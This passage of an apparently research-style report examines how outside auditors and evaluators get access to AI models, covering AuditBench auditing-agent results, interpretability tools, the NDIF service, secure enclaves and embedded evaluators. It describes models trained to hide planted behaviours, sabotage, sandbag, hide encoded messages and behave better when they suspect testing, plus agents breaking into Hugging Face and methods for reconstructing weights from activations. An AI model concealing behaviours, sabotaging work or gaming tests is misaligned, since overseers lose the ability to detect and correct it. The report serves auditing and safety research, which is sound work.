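Half the models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. They used only examples of good concealment for half of each group, and a stronger method that also penalised examples of confession for the other half.

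The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. In each run it could chat with the target and use one additional tool. It continued until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses. The run counted as a success if another AI model judged that any of the guesses matched the real behaviour. Allowing ten guesses made this more lenient than the original game. With 16 runs for each combination of target model and tool set, and 13 tool sets, the experiment comes to about 11,600 runs.

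| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and bulk sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and bulk prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the target model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran the target on all of them and returned all the results at once. With text completion, for example, the target continued raw text outside the usual chat format, and its continuations often revealed what it had learned. When the agent had to write such inputs one at a time, it did no better than with chat alone. The agent never used single text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

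The agent was still exploring, because it could steer each batch with a hint based on what it had already seen, but it got up to 100 results per round. A researcher whose jobs wait in a long queue could work the same way, and AuditBench suggests that larger rounds can adequately replace many small ones. But the comparison involved a small AI model that made little use of single attempts, so an expert might gain less from batching.

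On models with the weaker concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the models had learned from documents, but made almost no difference if they had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger concealment training, the agent did three to four percentage points worse with the tools.

One of the successes involved a model that was sceptical about AI regulation when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features about regulation and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy. Two of the bulk tools led to 15 successes each.

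In other cases the agent had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also wasted time on false confessions, which models often made when steered towards honesty.

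In AuditBench, the agent could not choose what to run through the autoencoder. It received features from 50 fixed prompts, which the researchers had already filtered. Two of the other white-box tools had the same limit, and only steering worked on the agent's own prompts. In the original game, the winning researcher had written a new prompt and investigated the results. The benchmark therefore shows how much a prepared set of internal readings helps an agent, but the agent might learn more by choosing its own experiments.

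### Newer evidence on white-box tools

A better tool can greatly change the result. Honesty steering was the worst tool in *AuditBench*, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tried an improved version on the models that had learned from documents. The success rate was 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original tool. The improvement came from applying the steering differently and using new examples to find the honesty direction. The paper leaves open whether the improved tool would work on the models that had learned from conversations, which were harder to audit.

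Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to read from a model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at oddities that nobody had planted. In one, the open-weight model Gemma was explaining a short program and gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. An agent suspected that the names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When it changed them to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

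The researchers then asked other agents to predict whether such a change would alter the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, and others could also use one of three tools, including a sparse autoencoder, that turn activations into words or labelled features. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but almost never included a claim that one caused the other.

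This result does not cover steering. Karvonen and colleagues excluded it because an agent that could intervene might run the experiment instead of predicting its outcome. An exploring researcher would do that, so the result is a reason to doubt passive readings but provides little evidence about interventions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes making such tools clearly useful to agents as an open challenge, but it relies on work by Karvonen's team for this point and does not add an independent test.

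The other two tools can also be wrong. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Galke Poech (2026) tested four of them in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* and found they were correct on 17% to 65% of samples. Current oracles also don't reliably indicate how confident an auditor should be in an answer.

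A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary sentences. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports that agents with this tool had a success rate of 12% to 15% in an auditing game, four to five times that of the alternatives. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims in the descriptions, but found that training the tool for too long could make it worse at some auditing tasks.

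In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to recognise models that deliberately performed below their ability under certain conditions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, access to inputs and outputs was not enough. White-box access is therefore worth having for some faults, but the evidence doesn't show that it makes audits succeed in general.

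### An agent inside a secure environment

None of these experiments took place in a secure environment with output review, so we can only infer how their results apply to one. The most useful figure comes from Karvonen and colleagues, whose agent ran 5 to 15 experiments per investigation at a total cost of about $1 to $2. The agent chose each change to the prompt, collected new answers and measured the difference, with no person involved between rounds.

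If such an agent worked on a closed model and could see its results immediately, it could finish all 15 rounds before any review, and its report would then need a single five-day review. If every result had to pass review before the agent saw it, the same investigation would spend 75 working days waiting. An agent shortens the work in each round but not the review, so seeing results before review would matter more for agents than for people.

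Running many investigations at once would lengthen the queue. *AuditBench* needed 896 runs for each set of tools. An outside group with one slot on a shared machine might wait longer for its agents' jobs than for the output review, unless the developer set aside enough computing power.

People would still have to check the agent's conclusions, and a summary may not be enough. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent tested these models and two harmless ones, generating about 2,100 transcripts. A human auditor then had two hours to decide which models were the saboteurs.

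The auditor classified all five models correctly. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models, even though these models had not been trained to hide what they did. Summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but the evidence disappeared when the agent condensed thousands of them into one report. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

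An outside researcher who received only an approved report would have missed two of the saboteurs. To find them, the researcher would need to read transcripts inside the environment, or the developer would have to release a selection of them. Reviewing all 2,100 transcripts for release would take one person about 350 hours, or more than nine weeks, at ten minutes per transcript.

Complete records can also reveal faults in the audit that a table of success rates would not. When Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 of their agent's transcripts, they found that some target models were inventing replies from the user. They traced this to a mistake in the training data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

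The developer would also have to trust the agent with the model. An agent that can run code on the system that holds the weights could damage that system or try to copy something out, either through its own fault or on someone's instructions. Vetting its human users would not rule this out. The developer could limit which tools the agent can call, as *AuditBench* does, and log every call.

Its written report would be harder to review than a table of error rates, because text can carry hidden information. In one of the *AuditBench* behaviours, the model slips encoded messages into text when it believes it is producing training data. A checker who looked only for obvious secrets might miss such messages. The developer could ask for results in a fixed format and keep free text inside the environment, where the researcher could still read it.

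Outsiders have reason to be wary too. The agent would have to run inside the offline environment, and the developer's own agent would be the easiest to provide, but the auditors would then depend on a model from the company they were auditing. Researchers could avoid this by choosing an open-weight agent and testing it elsewhere first. Karvonen and colleagues report successful investigations with the open-weight model Qwen3.5 at less than a tenth of the cost of their usual agent, although they expect more capable agents to find more interesting behaviours and explore more hypotheses.

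## The National Deep Inference Fabric: interpretability through a shared queue

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) lets researchers study the internals of large AI models on a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Northeastern University developed the service, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. As on OpenSAFELY, researchers send code to a remote machine and wait for it to run. But NDIF hosts open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware could run elsewhere, and it sends results straight to the researcher's computer. NDIF therefore gives an idea of how much a queue slows exploration when nobody has to approve the question or check the results.

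### Why researchers share a model

The largest models don't fit on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte of GPU memory. Researchers have to split it across many GPUs, often in several machines, and adapt their experiments to the split.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, argue that this keeps researchers on smaller models. For 184 interpretability papers, they looked up the largest model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available. The median released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019 and 2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

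These counts don't prove that hardware is the reason. Small models are easier to analyze, and some questions, such as how a model represents an Othello board, don't need a large one. But researchers who want to study abilities that only large models have can't avoid the hardware problem.

### One experiment, from laptop to server and back

NNsight, NDIF's free software, works with ordinary PyTorch code, which most AI researchers already use. In one of its developers' examples, a researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the prompt "The truth is the" to see what the model writes next if three neurons in one layer are strongly active. The three main lines of code run the prompt remotely, set those neurons to 10 at the last token, and save the output.

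NNsight records each line of the researcher's code in an intervention graph instead of executing it immediately. The graph lists the operations, with links showing which ones need the results of others. Some links copy a value out of the model for the researcher's code to use, and others write a changed value back in. The links can't form a loop. For example, a researcher can't use a value from layer 20 to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

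The experiment then goes through four steps:

1. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF's server, which queues it for the model the researcher chose.
2. When its turn comes, the server runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points.
3. The server stores the values that the researcher marked for saving and notifies the researcher's computer.
4. NNsight downloads these values, and the researcher's program continues as if it had computed them itself.

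In the example, the change makes the model write "lie" instead of "truth". The researcher could now change one neuron at a time to find out which ones matter, and send the next request immediately.

The server deletes intermediate values once no later operation needs them, so a researcher who forgets to save something has to run the experiment again. NNsight can catch some other mistakes before the request joins the queue by running the code on fake data that have the right dimensions but no content. This can reveal, for instance, that two lists of numbers have different lengths. OpenSAFELY's dummy data have a similar purpose.

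Researchers can also combine several runs of the model in one request, and later runs can use values from earlier ones. For example, a single request could compute the steering direction that Heidari's team used and then steer with it, because the researcher can write the second step without seeing the first step's results. Nanda's Othello work would still have needed separate requests, since he chose each step after seeing the previous result.

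### How long a request takes

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a server that the researcher has to set up alone. They tested both with activation patching, which means copying activations from one run into another, as Nanda did with his neuron. Each run covered 32 examples. The table shows average times in seconds.

| Model | Setting up, own server | Setting up, NDIF | Running, own server | Running, NDIF |
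|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million weights | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 43.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Setup is faster on NDIF because the model is already in memory. Each run is slower, mainly because the request and the results travel over the network. Across the ten models tested, this added between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds.

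Researchers with their own server load the model only once, so NDIF's advantage shrinks as they run more experiments. With the 70-billion-weight model, NDIF saves about 43 seconds at the start and loses about 0.4 seconds per run, so the private server would catch up after about 114 runs. But many researchers don't have their own server, and a few tenths of a second hardly matter to someone who then spends several minutes studying a plot.

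The half-second delay in Liu and Heer's experiment affected every interaction with a chart, whereas NDIF's users can download a set of results and explore it on their own computers without further network delay.

If each token produces 4,096 two-byte numbers at one layer, the activations for a million tokens come to about 8 GB. Downloading them at 60 MB per second, the speed in one of the developers' tests, would take more than two minutes. It is usually quicker to do the calculation on the server and return only the answer. Petals, an earlier system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, has to send activations to the researcher and back for each change. NDIF was much faster than Petals at experiments that change activations, though the two took about the same time when the researcher only ran the model.

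### Sharing one model

NDIF keeps one shared copy of each model in memory. In the version the 2024 paper describes, the server runs requests one after another. Each experiment changes activations only temporarily, so the next user gets the original model. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, let researchers run any code they liked on a model. Because they could interfere with each other, each researcher needed a separate copy.

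To test the queue under load, the developers simulated between 1 and 100 users sending requests to the 8-billion-weight Llama model over 30 seconds. Each request ran a prompt of up to 24 words and saved the output of one random layer. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and response times became more variable.

A simple calculation shows why the line is straight. If N requests arrive together and each takes s seconds, the last user gets a result after

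q = N·s

seconds, and the average user after about half that time. The wait depends on the length of the jobs as much as on their number. Suppose that a researcher on the 70-billion-weight model always finds 100 patching experiments ahead in the queue, at two seconds each. The wait is just over three minutes. For the hypothetical project with 30 rounds of 45 minutes' work, this would add about an hour and 40 minutes to three working days.

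If only ten jobs are ahead but each trains a probe for ten minutes, the researcher waits 100 minutes in every round, and the project takes almost seven working days longer. The load test used only tiny requests, so it is weak evidence about this situation. A service that runs jobs strictly in order could protect exploration by limiting job length or giving long jobs a separate queue.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues planned to let several users' experiments share a single run of the model, which would shorten the queue. NDIF's website now describes users as sharing models simultaneously, but it doesn't report a new load test.

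### The service in 2025 and 2026

The paper, published at a major machine-learning conference in 2025, describes a selection of models that NDIF keeps loaded. Its acknowledgements mention the testers of a pilot for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. According to NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, by April 2026 researchers could also have models loaded on demand, including checkpoints (copies saved during training). The examples on that page include the 405-billion-weight Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. NDIF's sign-up page also lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

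Loading models on demand gives researchers more choice but may bring back the wait that sharing removed. The 70-billion-weight model took 44 seconds to load in the tests, and a larger one would probably take longer. If all the GPUs are busy, researchers may also have to wait for a free one.

NDIF's *The Fabric* describes the hardware and Workbench, a browser tool for people who don't want to write code. It says experiments may take only a fraction of a second, but doesn't give typical waiting times, limits on job length or a record of outages. The measured times therefore come from the developers' tests, and a user's times might differ in a busy week.

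### What NDIF leaves out of the cycle

New users register for a free key that identifies them to the server. The computing resources are for research and education, and users need a US affiliation or collaborator. Some developers of open-weight models require permission to download them, and NDIF relies on that permission. NDIF does not describe any application for a particular research question, so researchers need no amendment when their question changes.

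It also doesn't describe any output review. The server returns whatever the researcher saved, and the researcher can show it to anyone. In the formula for elapsed time, A is only the time it takes to register, and a and r are zero. That leaves n·(w + q), the time spent on the work and in the queue.

NDIF can operate without output review because the model weights are already public. If a reviewer refused to release a file of activations, the researcher could download the model and compute the same file elsewhere. The prompts also don't usually contain personal records. For similar reasons, the debate about secure access focuses on closed models. RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, excluded open models from its paper on the subject (2026).

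There is still some reason for caution when a model's weights are public. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues warn that people could use their tools to find and exploit weaknesses in models. Someone with enough hardware could do this without NDIF, but few people can run a model with 405 billion weights at home, so a free service makes misuse somewhat easier. Registration gives NDIF some idea of who its users are. Checking each result would add little protection, because anyone NDIF refused could still work on a smaller model or rent a server.

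### What researchers wanted from closed models

NDIF's developers cite *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), a study of what outsiders would need if companies opened their models through a similar interface. It combines a review of 66 AI safety papers with 12 interviews.

They began with papers that five AI organisations had published since 2020, added papers that cited these, and recorded how each team obtained its models. Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built, 9 used open models and 2 used a mixture. None relied only on a company's public interface, but 5 of the 15 evaluation papers did.

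Most interviews lasted about half an hour. Seven interviewees, all at universities, said access strongly influenced which projects they pursued. One complained that a company might replace a model halfway through a study without telling its users. Others wanted to know how a model had been trained, because they couldn't otherwise tell whether a worrying behaviour came directly from the training data.

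Only two of the 12 interviewees worked on interpretability. One researcher said that for such work "you'd need everything", including full code access to the model. Another thought that some experiments could map a model's structure without showing anyone the exact numbers inside it.

Bucknall and Trager left access to model internals out of the interface they recommended because they considered such access too sensitive and the methods that needed it too immature. The second reason has weakened since 2023, when much of this research used toy models. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, researchers used sparse autoencoders on a commercial model.

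The table compares the main needs in the study with what NDIF provides.

| Need | On NDIF |
|---|---|
| The probabilities of possible next tokens | Yes |
| Reading and changing activations | Yes, though not recommended for closed models in 2023 |
| Further training of the model | Small add-on modules, which the user can train on the server |
| A model that doesn't change during a study | Yes, because the published weights stay available elsewhere |
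| Related models of different sizes | Yes, for example the Llama 3.1 family |
| Details of the training data | Only what the model's developer has published |
| The most capable closed models | No |

The last row matters most to researchers who study abilities that appear first in the largest models. One interviewee wanted to understand how models handle an instruction such as "let X stand for sunflowers". In 2023, the best commercial models did this easily but large open models struggled, so there was little point in looking for the mechanism in the open ones. Today's open models are much better, but researchers still can't use NDIF to check whether a particular closed model has a hidden goal.

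Bucknall and Trager say almost nothing about speed. They mention that security measures might slow an interface down, and suggest that companies could run the research version separately so that paying customers don't notice. The interview passages they published contain no requests about how quickly results should come back. This doesn't show that researchers would accept a long wait, because most interviewees worked outside interpretability, and they were describing interfaces that answered immediately.

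### If someone had to check the returned values

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could use their system for closed models, and encourage them to. The queue would probably work as it does now. But the company would have to decide which saved values to release, and NDIF has no experience making that decision.

Activations are harder to release safely than they look. Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations could work out a model's weights approximately. A single simple layer shows how. It turns an input x into an output

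y = W·x + b

where W and b are its weights. If a researcher can set x to any value and read y, an input of all zeros reveals b. An input with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere then reveals one column of W, after subtracting b. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,097 results are enough to reconstruct the whole layer.

Each of those results would look like an ordinary list of activations. As with the tables about 26 and 27 patients, the risk comes from combining releases. A reviewer would therefore have to consider the latest file together with everything the researcher had already received.

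NNsight's design would make part of this easier. The graph lists every operation and marks every value that will leave the server, and the test with fake data can show the size of those values before the experiment runs. Software could use this information to decide which values a person should review and to track how much each researcher had received. Researchers could also train a probe on the server and download only its accuracy, which fits the interviewee's suggestion that some experiments don't require anyone to see the exact numbers.

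Judging an experiment's purpose from its graph would be much harder, because someone studying why a model refuses harmful requests might save the same direction as someone who wants to switch the refusals off.

If a person had to review every saved value before its release, the speed of the queue would hardly matter. Even counting only working hours, the two-day review typical of OpenSAFELY would take more than 20,000 times as long as the 2.4 seconds NDIF needed for the 70-billion-weight model. Letting researchers view results inside the system would avoid most of these waits, but they could no longer work with the numbers on their own computers or discuss them freely.

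NDIF's tests measured response times, so they don't show how much delay reduces what researchers find. But the service would be a convenient place to test this with randomly assigned waits, because it could delay volunteers' results while everyone worked on the same public model.

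## Outside evaluators of closed frontier models

NDIF's users can read and change activations, but only in models that anyone can download. Evaluators who test closed models before release have usually had no access to activations. They send prompts, read the answers and sometimes read the reasoning the model writes first. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. Later that year, Google tested sealed environments for outside evaluations, and Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let evaluators work inside their own systems.

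### Why evaluators want to see inside

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that tests using only prompts and answers are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off). An evaluator limited to such tests has to guess the trigger, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. An evaluator with white-box access can search for the trigger using gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

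Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wrote *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. The piece adds a newer argument, that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better during them. In an experiment on OpenAI's o3, researchers removed the parts of its written reasoning in which it suspected a test, and its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

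A model's activations can show awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put in writing. Anthropic looked for this in its model Claude Mythos Preview, using probes built from contrasting prompts and a tool that puts activations into words. It found unstated awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Heidari's team saw a similar gap in the models it probed.

Not all of this evidence requires access to activations. The o3 experiment changed text, so a developer could offer that kind of editing without giving anyone access to the model's internals. The Mythos result does depend on activations, but nobody knows how often the model actually suspected a test, so the 6.5% can't be checked against a true rate.

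Apollo and AVERI want outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning, its activations and versions with fewer safeguards, and to be able to fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. They also say that if a developer's own evaluators relied on a particular kind of access, outsiders should get something functionally equivalent, unless the developer can show that outsiders don't need it or that an alternative works as well. Equivalent access would include steering, which Anthropic has used to reduce its models' recognition of tests and see how their behaviour changes.

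Giving evaluators the same tools as employees would help exploration because they would no longer have to explain in advance what they hoped to find with a tool. But the demand for parity doesn't cover waiting times. An employee who sees an odd result can run the next experiment within minutes, while an outsider who waits a week for each result would learn much less from the same tools.

### What developers risk

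In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) draw on three workshops and 39 experts to identify seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, accidental exposure, manipulation of the model, bypassing of its safeguards, compromised login details, and persistent access. They rate how severe each would be for six kinds of access, from sending prompts to using the developer's computers.

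Output review mainly addresses the first three of the seven risks, because these involve something leaving the environment. A reviewer reading result files wouldn't notice a stolen password or an account someone forgot to close. Vetting, activity logs and expiry dates protect better against those, and they don't make researchers wait between experiments. A developer that checks every result by hand would therefore slow exploration a great deal and still leave several risks unaddressed.

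Some of the recommended principles conflict with exploration. Under "least privilege", evaluators get only the access their task requires, but in exploratory work they often don't know the task until they are halfway through. Time-limited access causes a similar problem if a surprising result comes in the last week.

The severity ratings are indicative and come from expert discussion, so they don't measure how often evaluators cause such harm. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely. Google, which would have to grant this kind of access, supported the RUSI project. Even so, the first recommendation in RUSI's overview of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation.

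### Access levels and the EU's 20 working days

Charnock and colleagues describe access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have. They combine these into three levels. The last column shows how they match each level to a standard in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act.

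| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and reasoning; versions with fewer safeguards | Minimal | At least 20 working days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning and the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | At least 20 working days | State of the art |
| AL3 | AL2, plus activations, gradients and freer forms of training | Comprehensive | More than 20 working days | More innovative |

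Deeper access can make up for some lost time. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-token answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At AL2, the evaluator can read the answer's probability from a single run. This shortens the experiment but not the wait for review.

On Charnock and colleagues' reading, the Code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. It is less definite about the access companies must give outside evaluators, which has to be "appropriate" and can mean any of the three standards in the table. Apollo and AVERI point out that the Code mentions activations and gradients, but as things a developer's in-house evaluators should have where appropriate. Neither reading gives outsiders a firm claim to activations, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree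 about what the Code requires.

Twenty working days is not long if each result has to wait for review. With D days of access, the number of complete rounds is

n = D / (w + q + r), rounded down

In the hypothetical project, each round takes 0.1 day of work and running time. A five-day review raises that to 5.1 days, so the project could complete three rounds in its 20 days, and the fourth result would arrive on day 21. A single run that failed because of a typo would use up about a quarter of the period. The project could complete nine rounds with a two-day review and 200 with inside viewing.

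Evaluators could batch their experiments, but they would still have only two chances to change direction after an unexpected result, whereas Nanda's Othello project took at least ten rounds.

Evaluators have often had less time than the Code provides for. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, too short to get even one result back from a five-day review. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat those that fail. They did not measure this, but it fits what interpretability researchers report about their own work. However, with longer access, the developer's staff have to supervise the evaluators for longer, and the model may change before release so that the findings no longer apply to it.

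### A restricted interface

A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let outsiders request certain operations, much as NDIF does for open models. If software returns the results, the evaluator can start the next experiment immediately. Developers already offer a little of this. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have given government institutes in Britain and the United States scores from the classifiers that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content.

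Evaluators have to wait when they need an operation that the interface doesn't offer. *Stories in Space*, for example, would have had to stop when its first attempt at steering failed if the interface had exposed only one layer. The developer would then have had to decide whether to open the other layers, which is effectively a project amendment.

Apollo and AVERI's proposal for steering would have the same limitation. The evaluator could turn a model's recognition of tests up or down without receiving the direction that controls it. That is enough to test whether the model behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it, but it wouldn't help an evaluator look for a direction the developer hadn't found.

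Developers have a reason to keep such interfaces narrow. Activations can give away a model's weights, and even the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens can reveal its size. In the last step of a typical language model, a matrix W turns h, a list of d numbers, into z, a list with a score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W·h

Each list z comes from d numbers, so the lists can vary in only d independent directions, even though the vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens. An evaluator who collects more than d lists and counts these directions learns d, the width of the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used this kind of analysis on commercial models in 2024. A developer could make it harder by rounding the scores or returning only the highest few, but this would also make honest evaluators' measurements less precise.

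### An isolated environment with controlled export

A second arrangement gives evaluators more freedom inside a sealed system and controls what leaves it. Much of the work on it comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outside evaluations must examine a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Pour Demain has since published a white paper with a design for doing this securely. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, on the blog of Tinfoil, the company whose platform Pour Demain used to test it.

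The design relies on a secure enclave, which is a processor that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. An experiment would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator each check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The developer then loads the model, and the evaluator loads prompts and code.
2. The evaluator's code records activations, steers the model, calculates gradients, or looks at which parts of the network process each token.
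3. An export control checks what the code wants to send out, records it, and lets through only what the two sides have agreed.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a very similar design. A standard interface for the second step would let evaluators take measurements without seeing the weights, and an export process would limit how much of the model they could reconstruct. The hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the complete system is still a proposal because the interface has yet to be built and tested.

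Pour Demain has shown that part of it works by running GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave and recording its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from AISI. Encryption made the runs 33% to 38% slower. Recording activations also slows the model, because the tool turns off a shortcut that normally speeds it up. In one set of measurements, a task took 0.445 seconds with the shortcut and no encryption, 1.567 seconds with the recording tool and no encryption, and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and encryption.

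These slowdowns hardly matter for exploration. Encryption would lengthen a ten-minute job to about 14 minutes. The type of export control matters more. If software applies a fixed rule, such as allowing probe scores but not raw activations, the evaluator sees the result at once. If a person has to decide, the evaluator again has to wait for output review. Nobody appears to have measured how long such decisions would take for a closed model.

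Enclaves also make inside viewing difficult. An enclave keeps its contents secret partly because nobody can log in to it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that its operating system needs to have the keyboard, screen and remote login disabled. An evaluator therefore sees only what has already left the enclave, unlike a user of an American research data centre. Every round includes an export decision, so k equals n.

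There are two possible ways around this. An AI agent could run inside the enclave, choose its own experiments and export only a final report. Or the developer could send results from the enclave to a second secure environment, where the evaluator would view them before review. The second option might reveal the evaluator's prompts to the developer, and keeping those secret is one of the main reasons to use an enclave.

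Evaluators don't want their test questions to leak into a model's training data, because later scores would then mean little. Trask and colleagues report a trial designed to prevent such leaks. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller closed models, into an enclave. AVERI tested the model with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts. The enclave kept the weights hidden from the evaluators, and the prompts and answers hidden from Google.

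The procedure suited a fixed test. Code ran only after both sides had approved it, the evaluators received overall results, and the enclave then shut down. A researcher doing exploratory work would need both sides to approve each new script, and an overall score does little to show what to try next. The software can reduce this burden a little by letting either side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only listed functions that can't send data out. A developer could similarly approve a list of harmless operations once and let evaluators combine them as they liked.

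In an earlier trial, in 2024, AISI and Anthropic tested the method with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, the only running time given for the method. Reaching agreement beforehand is more likely to be the slow part. In *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks Google's security, legal and engineering staff for their work on the Gemini trial but doesn't say how long they spent on it.

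Interpretability researchers would need to record activations from a closed model. The Gemini trial used a closed model but tested only its answers, and Pour Demain's test recorded activations from an open model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those that exist.

### Evaluators inside the company

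An embedded evaluator works on the developer's own systems and can see results without exporting them. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators and committed his company to admitting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee level" access.

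Apollo Research welcomed the idea, though speed had little to do with it. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that testing a finished model comes too late. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Apollo traces that incident to a much earlier stage of development, when only someone inside the company could have looked for the problem.

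OpenAI had already given outsiders access twice before the pledges. Two staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they first had two days on site and were invited back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having much worse judgement than human researchers. With more time, they could have checked more of the material themselves.

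The other visit, from 21 July to 11 August, was to review the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one person. OpenAI's staff accompanied the two evaluators, who worked on company devices that never left the building. The evaluators could see results immediately, but only during visits.

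Anthropic carried out its promise first. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access like an employee's. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without permission. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

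OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four groups, including Transluce, which will examine OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire, an interpretability company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes most of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers Apollo's part.

| Developer and evaluator | People and time | What the evaluator can use | Publication |
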